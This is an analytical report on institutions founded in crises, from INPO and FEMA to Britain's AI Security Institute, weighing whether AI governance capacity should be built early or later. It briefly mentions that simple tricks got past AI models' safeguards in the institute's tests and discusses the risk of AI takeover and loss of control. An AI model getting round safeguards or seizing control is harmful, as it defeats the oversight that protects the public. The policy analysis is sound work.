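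Negotiators drafted the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, even more quickly. The American, British and Soviet teams met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and finished the text ten days later, but their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The United States and Britain had proposed a treaty with much the same scope in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev had exchanged private letters since 1961, and Averell Harriman, who led the American team, had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War.

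The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had no agreement on inspections to draw on. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests, and Moscow offered three. They left underground tests out of the treaty, and governments did not agree to ban those until 1996. The treaty has lasted, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

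### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and shut off cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but no one passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Since 1980 it has sent teams of experienced operators into plants to look for bad practice. It also circulates reports of near misses.

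INPO began with staff trained by the US Navy, which had run reactors in submarines since the 1950s and had taught thousands of people strict operating habits. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, and many of his employees were also Navy veterans. INPO's member companies had the money to fund it and a strong motive to do so, because another accident at any plant might have led the government to close every plant.

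At first, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had no way to make a company listen, and no older industry body had built up that authority. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant without much effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then took his criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Founding INPO took nine months, but about eight years passed before it showed that it could help to remove the head of a member company.

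Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, attributes much of its influence to peer pressure among chief executives. They met regularly and heard one another's ratings, and the pressure grew as they got used to this. INPO still operates, and the world's nuclear companies copied much of its approach when they founded an international association after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

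### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

President George W. Bush opened a White House office for homeland security within a month of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress created a full department in November 2002, and most of its 22 agencies joined on 1 March 2003, with about 170,000 staff. A national commission had proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, before the attacks, and the staff, ships and offices already existed. But the department had no shared management, and its agencies could not draw on their separate histories to create it.

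One of those agencies was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states after disasters. FEMA had performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, rebuilt it during the Clinton administration and won praise from both parties. After the merger, terrorism became the priority, FEMA lost some of its disaster preparedness work to other parts of the department, and experienced staff left. Michael Brown, who became director in 2003, had spent most of the 1990s working for an association of horse breeders.

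Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,300 people. Thousands waited for days in New Orleans without enough food or water, and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said he learned only on 1 September about the crowd at the city's convention centre. FEMA had paid for a 2004 exercise based on a very similar hypothetical storm, but officials had not finished the resulting plans.

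FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security explains only part of what went wrong during Hurricane Katrina. FEMA had also failed when it was independent, New Orleans ordered people to leave less than a day before the storm, and the flood walls broke because engineers had designed them badly. The Coast Guard is a useful comparison because it joined the same department, but the law required it to stay intact, with its own commander and missions. Its crews rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. A reorganisation can speed up the loss of trust and working relationships in every agency it breaks up.

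The department has lasted. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA back much of the work it had lost and required its head to have experience in emergency management, as Witt had.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. The British government announced a Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April, and in May Prime Minister Boris Johnson put Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, in charge, reporting directly to him. The taskforce ordered seven vaccines of four types before anyone knew which would work. On 8 December, less than eight months after the taskforce began, a woman in Coventry became the first person to receive the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial.

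Most of the slow work behind Britain's Covid-19 vaccine effort came before 2020. Oxford University's vaccine used a harmless virus as a carrier, which its scientists had already tested in people, including in a 2018 trial against MERS, a related coronavirus. BioNTech had worked on messenger RNA since 2008 and on an influenza vaccine with Pfizer since 2018. Research on MERS had shown how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Britain already had a national network for clinical trials and an experienced regulator. Bingham had decades of contacts in the industry and knew which companies could deliver.

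Britain did not have enough vaccine factories. Ministers had announced a national manufacturing centre near Oxford in 2018, but it was unfinished when the pandemic began, and its owners sold it in 2022. Bingham left the taskforce at the end of 2020, as planned. The government divided the taskforce's work between two other bodies in 2022, and she has criticised ministers for failing to keep its expertise.

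The taskforce got Britain early access to vaccines that others had invented and that the companies would have sold to somebody anyway. A buyer with money and good judgement can do this in months.

NHS Test and Trace, set up the same spring, is the best evidence of how much money and political support can do by themselves. Its head, Dido Harding, also reported to Johnson, and its budget was £37 billion over two years. England began with few laboratories able to run the tests at scale and only small local contact-tracing teams, and the new organisation relied heavily on national call centres instead of those teams. It built an enormous testing capacity, but in October 2021 a committee of MPs concluded that it had not achieved its main aim of breaking chains of infection so that people could return to normal life. The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce isn't exact, because tracing millions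 of contacts is harder than buying vaccines. But both bodies worked under the same prime minister in the same emergency with plenty of money, and only the Taskforce had years of directly relevant work to draw on.

### Britain's AI taskforce

British ministers, alarmed by ChatGPT's success rather than by any disaster, announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Its original purpose was to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. By September this had changed to testing the most dangerous abilities of the most capable models.

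Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported jointly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the science secretary, whose department had about 1,500 civil servants. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total was 3 years when he arrived and 50 after 11 weeks. By 30 October, after 18 weeks, Hogarth (2023) put it at 150. This total is generous because it counts all the experience of a professor who keeps his university post, and it does not measure whether the team can run a test. But no department had hired AI researchers nearly this fast before.

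The taskforce brought a combined 150 years of experience into government in 18 weeks by drawing on universities, companies and charities. Yarin Gal came from Oxford and kept his position there. Jade Leung had written an Oxford thesis on governing AI and led governance work at OpenAI. The taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, including Redwood Research, RAND and ARC Evals. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. Several of the partners were only a few years old, but their staff came from earlier AI safety research, much of it funded by donors.

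The government supplied the experience of Whitehall that the taskforce's researchers lacked. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, so he knew how to get decisions made there. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as well as Yoshua Bengio.

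The taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when it became the AI Safety Institute. In March 2024 the government revealed that the institute had tested a model before its release. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, announced its first public results, from tests run in April on publicly available models. Even basic tricks got past the models' safeguards. By then the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and had announced an office in San Francisco.

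The first results were published eleven months after Hogarth arrived. The American institute, with far less money, also needed about a year. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the steps that must happen in sequence to turn experienced researchers into a government testing team may take roughly a year.

### What money, a chair and a prime minister bought

The £100 million helped the Frontier AI Taskforce less than the sum suggests. The Taskforce (2023) said that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and admitted that it could not match what companies paid. It offered them the chance to build the first team of its kind in a G7 government. Money was more useful for computing, since the team needed machines to run large experiments.

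Hogarth's standing helped with recruitment. After a trip to California, he wrote that AI researchers had been telling their contacts to join the taskforce, and that some people had used their goodwill with company leaders to help it. Such favours depend on friendships and reputations that took years to form, and a chair from outside the field would have found it harder to get them.

Sunak's support removed obstacles that money and reputation could not. He released Ilott from Downing Street. In June 2023, while he was courting large AI companies, they promised the British government early access to their models. The summit he had called also gave the team a deadline for having something to show.

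Hiring rules were another obstacle. The civil service must normally fill jobs by open competition, while AI companies often have a candidate at work within a week of applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in 2024, in which the Commission let the institute hire a small number of specialists without open competition, provided that it interviewed them properly and reported what it had done. As the reports came in, the Commission allowed more such appointments, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations. The institute had to show that it would use the small allowance properly before it could get a larger one.

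The institute grew from one researcher to more than 30 in its first 11 months, and to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. These are minimum figures, but they imply a net gain of about three people a month in both periods. Pay, vetting, competition from companies and the limit on how many newcomers a new team can absorb at once could each explain this steady pace.

### Four names and three prime ministers

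The UK's AI Security Institute had four names in its first two years. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its current name on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to Security Matters, Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, on the grounds that frontier models themselves carry serious security risks.

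Renaming an institute does little damage if it keeps its budget, staff and methods. AISI continued its research on losing control of AI after its name changed, though critics could reasonably have expected that work to stop. Alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend) and control are still on its list of research areas, and it has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams working on alignment.

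The institute has also survived two changes of prime minister, from Sunak to Keir Starmer in 2024 and then to Andy Burnham. It receives £66 million a year and has about 200 staff. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reports that it had tested more than 30 models by March 2026. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million but did not specify over how many years. If spread over four years, the money would raise the annual budget by about 45%.

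The AI Security Institute's leaders have changed more often than its purpose. Its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500 for a director who would lead as an equal with a chief research officer. Its advert for the other post, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000, which gives an idea of what technical knowledge costs even in government. By September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors in November.

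Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in building the institute's research. She stayed on as vice-chair, and Ilott now runs the department's work on emerging technology and AI, so new directors can still ask the people who made the early decisions. The American office has had less continuity.

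Britain never gave the institute legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, a minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. The institute has done well by relying on goodwill. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the White House made a short-lived request to keep new models from the institute, which led Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, to conclude that the institute can no longer take such access for granted.

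They suggest that the institute rely more on assets a foreign government cannot withdraw. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, which could become the industry's standard tool. The institute could also help set requirements for British firms that test AI, and do research on verifying AI agreements. This would spread its work thinner, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. A law giving it access to models sold in Britain would address the weakness more directly, but a company could respond by releasing its models there later, and Washington might object.

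The institute has also neglected some relationships at home. In September 2026 Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away. Because the institute exists by ministers' choice, it may need supporters in Parliament if a minister loses interest. A late reply is easy to put right, but the institute developed close to the prime minister and has had little reason to build relationships with backbenchers.

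### What the founders did not have to build

Almost every successful institution in this section relied on something that took years to build, but the people who built it had seldom foreseen the crisis. The Navy trained reactor operators to run submarines. Most of the researchers who joined Hogarth had chosen their field out of scientific interest or worry, without expecting a British taskforce to need them. Much of the case for waiting therefore still holds. If universities, companies and armed forces already produce the people that an institution created in a crisis needs, a donor who builds the institution early may add little.

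Some parts of these institutions had no everyday use, and were ready only because people had worked on them in advance. Diplomats had drafted the test ban because they wanted one. Scientists had worked on MERS vaccines because they expected more coronavirus outbreaks, and after the 2014 Ebola epidemic the British government had paid for research on diseases that offered companies little profit. ARC Evals had tested models for dangerous abilities when few customers were asking for it. Where no such work existed, as with inspections for underground tests or INPO's authority over its members, the founders either left that part out or spent years on it.

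### The institutions nobody remembers

These cases are also a biased sample, because people write books about institutions that worked. Let s be the true share of crisis-built institutions that succeed, a the chance that people remember a success, and b the chance that they remember a failure. The share of successes among the remembered cases is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If half of the institutions created within months of a crisis succeed, and people remember 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, then 80% of the cases they remember are successes. These numbers are invented, but selective memory of this kind can make a method that works half the time look reliable.

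The failures during Katrina are remembered because more than a thousand people died, but quieter ones are easily forgotten. After the oil shock of 1979, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to make fuel from coal and shale, with roughly $20 billion to start and a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. The corporation had money and a president's support, but oil prices fell before it could produce much. It backed only a handful of projects and closed in 1986.

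A fair test would compare every agency founded in a crisis with those founded in calmer times. In 2002, the political scientist David Lewis traced the US federal agencies created since 1946 and found that 62% had closed by 1997, with changes in political control a main cause. His count does not separate out agencies founded in a crisis, so it gives only a base rate for survival. Survival is also a poor measure of success. The Vaccine Taskforce closed after it had done its main job, and the fact that the Department of Homeland Security is still open does not show that it has succeeded.

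## Arguments for building early and for waiting

Most institutions that governments created in a crisis relied on people and methods developed earlier for other reasons. A donor deciding what to fund now has to guess which AI governance assets will appear without their funding and when governments will make their main decisions about AI. Several writers offered advice on this in early 2026.

### Capacity first, rules later

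In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict AI rules for now but quickly build the ability to regulate. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock is a senior research fellow.

One argument for building early starts from four assumptions. AI may transform the world within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write flexible laws. If these hold, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably miss its best chance to respond proportionately.

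The argument depends heavily on the fourth assumption, for which Winter and Bullock give no figures. The record is mixed. Seismologists needed roughly ten years of sequential steps to prepare the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, but Britain's AI institute published its first test results eleven months after its chair arrived. Much of what Winter and Bullock recommend, such as hiring experts and evaluating models, resembles the British institute's work more than the seismologists'.

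Winter and Bullock do not want governments to write detailed rules early, because technology can quickly make them outdated. Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and personal computers made it largely obsolete almost at once. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its leading reasoning system. Changing the threshold would have required a new law, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models are covered and update the definition.

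One argument for building early is that governments should spend almost without limit on capacity, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost when the stakes are this high. But almost any project has a 5% chance of helping, so this argument gives governments no way to choose between projects. They would still have to choose, because expert staff and political goodwill are limited even when money is not.

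Libertarians object that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise it won't, but expects companies to prefer competent regulators if the public suddenly demands regulation. He and Winter left broader emergency powers off their list, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how governments can abuse them. One reader of Bullock's article replied that politics could undo the capacity. In June the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence, which the reader thought would make it hard to build an expert staff there.

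### Planning without a date

Toby Ord weighed early against late work on existential risk in a 2014 essay and returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He gives 2038 as his median date for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks planners should take the whole range seriously instead of picking a single year. He also thinks they cannot wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, because by then only crude responses will be left.

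Ord wants governments to prepare more for AI that arrives early, when the world is least ready. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk already do this, and that they undervalue work that takes five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same arithmetic, a five-year project is better than an immediate one if its result would be worth more than 1.25 times as much (1/0.8).

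This calculation probably overstates the case for slow governance projects. Ord counts a project as late only if transformative AI arrives first, but governments may settle a treaty or a law years before that. If there were a 2 in 5 chance of the main decisions coming within five years, the slow project would have to be worth about 1.7 times as much as a fast one. Ord's examples also tend to grow by themselves. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. A security clearance or a contact in a foreign ministry does not grow this way and needs upkeep.

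Ord also advises against relying on the details of today's world. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may make better chips. People who warned of early danger may have lost credibility if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, challenges the common view that donors should concentrate on the possibility of AI arriving soon. That view has two main supports: few people are working on the problem now, and a fast transition is more dangerous. Forethought replies that people can do more good if they have longer to gather resources and understand the problem. It compares the possibilities with a product:

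impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Forethought estimates that cutting the risk by 1 percentage point does 30% to 50% more good if AI automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. Someone would therefore have to cut the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a 1-point cut in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may manage this, but funders may not, because new organisations cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. It thinks longer timelines favour projects such as building a Chinese network of AI safety researchers.

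These figures are one group's judgements, and the group says it isn't very confident in them. Forethought also gives an argument for waiting. If transformative AI comes late, governments and other donors will have had more time to notice the risk and may deal with it without the early builders' help.

### Ideas lying around

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for preparing before a crisis in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962). He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought the job of people like him was to keep alternatives available until politicians could no longer avoid them.

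Friedman's own proposals show how long ideas can take to become policy. His 1962 book listed fourteen government activities that he considered unjustified, and by the time he wrote a later preface, the government had ended only one, the military draft. He credited events such as the Vietnam War and high inflation, not books like his, with changing public opinion.

The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar process in a 1984 study of the US federal government, which Cairney (2018) explains and updates in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*. Kingdon pictured three separate streams, in which problems compete for attention, specialists develop solutions, and politics determines whether those in power have a reason to act. Major change becomes possible during a "policy window", when the three come together. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*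 (2026), a crisis or accident can open a window, as can people who promote a policy and spot their chance.

Policymakers' attention shifts quickly between subjects, while a workable proposal may need years or decades of revision before enough people accept it. Kingdon wrote that once a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." California's SB 53 fits this account, since Senator Wiener could draw on a finished expert report when he added transparency rules to the bill.

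Friedman and Kingdon were writing mainly about proposals, which cost almost nothing to keep. A draft law may need only light editing after ten years, but a team that tests AI models must be paid every month. Their argument therefore supports writing proposals early more strongly than it supports founding offices early.

### Reasons to wait

People who build early may aim at the wrong target, as Congress did with home taping. What they build also decays. For example, an expert loses contacts in Congress when aides leave.

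Crises can also make early work unnecessary. Cairney notes that governments often save time by copying a policy already tried elsewhere. Several American states have done this with SB 53. He also cites Peter Hall's 1993 study of British policymaking, which found that when a crisis discredits a whole approach, the old ideas and the people behind them lose influence. An expert who spent a decade winning the trust of one group of officials could then lose it when she needed it.

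Some policy windows are also predictable. Cairney cites research on Canada that found elections were their most frequent cause. Americans will elect a president in November 2028, so a group with a one-year project can plan to finish shortly before then.

These points do not all favour waiting equally. States could copy SB 53 only because Californians had spent two years on it, so somebody has to go first. Crises also often produce vague commitments, as Cairney notes, and officials need people who can turn them into working programmes. But public pressure can quickly make more policies possible. In April, Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance that a moratorium on building data centres would soon become law. By November, voters were rejecting data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Those measures varied, but few people would have predicted the margin.

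### Before the parties take sides

Party politics is another reason to start early. Before an issue becomes prominent, an organisation can advise both parties without either asking whose side it is on. Once the parties disagree, almost any recommendation will match one party's position, and the organisation will have to work harder to seem neutral. Its neutrality would be valuable because Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI.

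Americans are divided over the president's record, but not sharply divided over whether AI needs rules. The first row of the table comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The other two come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters that deserves less weight because its pollster is unnamed.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
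| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |

A July survey also found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*). Polls differ on which party has the advantage on AI. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on which party voters trust more with AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

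Competition with China is more divisive. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A group that calls for an AI slowdown may therefore look partisan sooner than one that calls for testing.

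Votes in Congress give less evidence of a gap between the parties. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The House had passed the budget bill containing it by 215 to 214, with no Democrat in favour, but members were mainly voting on taxes and health care. These votes and polls were each taken at a single time, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing. In the September survey, 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, so many could still form firm opinions.

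A group can probably still earn a reputation for neutrality on AI testing fairly easily, but the reputation may not last. Some Republicans came to see the Office of Technology Assessment as biased, even though it had a bipartisan board.

### Two assets and one decision

This example uses invented numbers to show how lead time, decay and an uncertain decision date combine. Suppose a funder wants two assets. Asset A, a working relationship between inspectors from two rival governments, takes four years to build, however much the funder spends. Asset B, a team of analysts recruited from existing groups, takes one year. Each is worth 100 points when complete and loses a quarter of its value each year it goes without upkeep. Governments make their main decision two years after AI becomes salient.

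If a funder waits until the issue is salient before starting A and B, A will not be ready in time. B will be ready a year before the decision and will be worth 75 points by then, or the full 100 with one year's upkeep. Waiting therefore loses all of A's value but little of B's. The table compares waiting with starting today and paying no upkeep.

| Salience arrives in | Decision comes in | A, started today | A, started at salience | B, started today | B, started at salience |
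|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 56 | 75 |
| 2 years | 4 years | 100 | 0 | 42 | 75 |
| 5 years | 7 years | 42 | 0 | 18 | 75 |
| 10 years | 12 years | 10 | 0 | 4 | 75 |

Starting B today without upkeep is worse than waiting in every row. Starting A today is the only way to have it, but it will come too late if salience arrives next year, and little of it will be left if salience takes ten years to arrive and nobody pays for upkeep.

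Now suppose that A costs $10 million to build and $2.5 million a year to maintain, and that the four dates are equally likely. A funder who starts today and pays for upkeep until the decision has a 75% chance of having A in time. Upkeep lasts for 0, 0, 3 or 8 years, or 2.75 years on average, so the expected cost is about $16.9 million. Starting today is worthwhile if having A at the decision is worth more than

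$16.9 million / 0.75 ≈ $22.5 million

Starting a year later would cut the chance from 75% to 50%. If there were also a 50% chance that A was the wrong kind of asset, the break-even value for starting today would double to $45 million. A substitute created during the crisis would make A worth less, since the funder would gain only the difference in value between the two.

Because AI became salient to legislators before voters, an asset that is late for one purpose may be early for another.

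### Could AI labour shorten the wait?

Forethought raises the possibility that funders could hire AI workers. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder could run as many copies as needed, all equally skilled, without searching for staff. That might cut B's lead time from a year to weeks. It would shorten A's lead time less, because A depends on people learning to trust one another.

People learn to trust each other partly through occasions when one could have let the other down and did not. If two inspectors need n such occasions, and r of them arise each year, then

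lead time = n / r

If building trust requires six occasions on which a government relies on the other side's word at real risk, and an average of one and a half arise each year, it will take four years. AI could translate documents, prepare agendas and design practice incidents, which might make each meeting more useful. But it can't easily make those occasions more frequent.

Officials might rely on each other more often when an issue becomes salient. In a crisis, they may need to do so several times a week, so six occasions could pass in a month. This favours waiting, but only for people whom officials call, and officials under pressure tend to call someone they already know.

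AI could also reduce the need for trust by helping to design safeguards like those in NASA's reporting scheme for pilots, or by checking that they work, though both sides would still have to accept the AI that did the checking. But AI might make personal trust more valuable. When anyone can produce a polished briefing in minutes, a congressional aide learns less about its author from reading it, and may rely more on people whose facts have held up before. If this guess is right, cheap AI labour strengthens the case for starting early on A and waiting on B.
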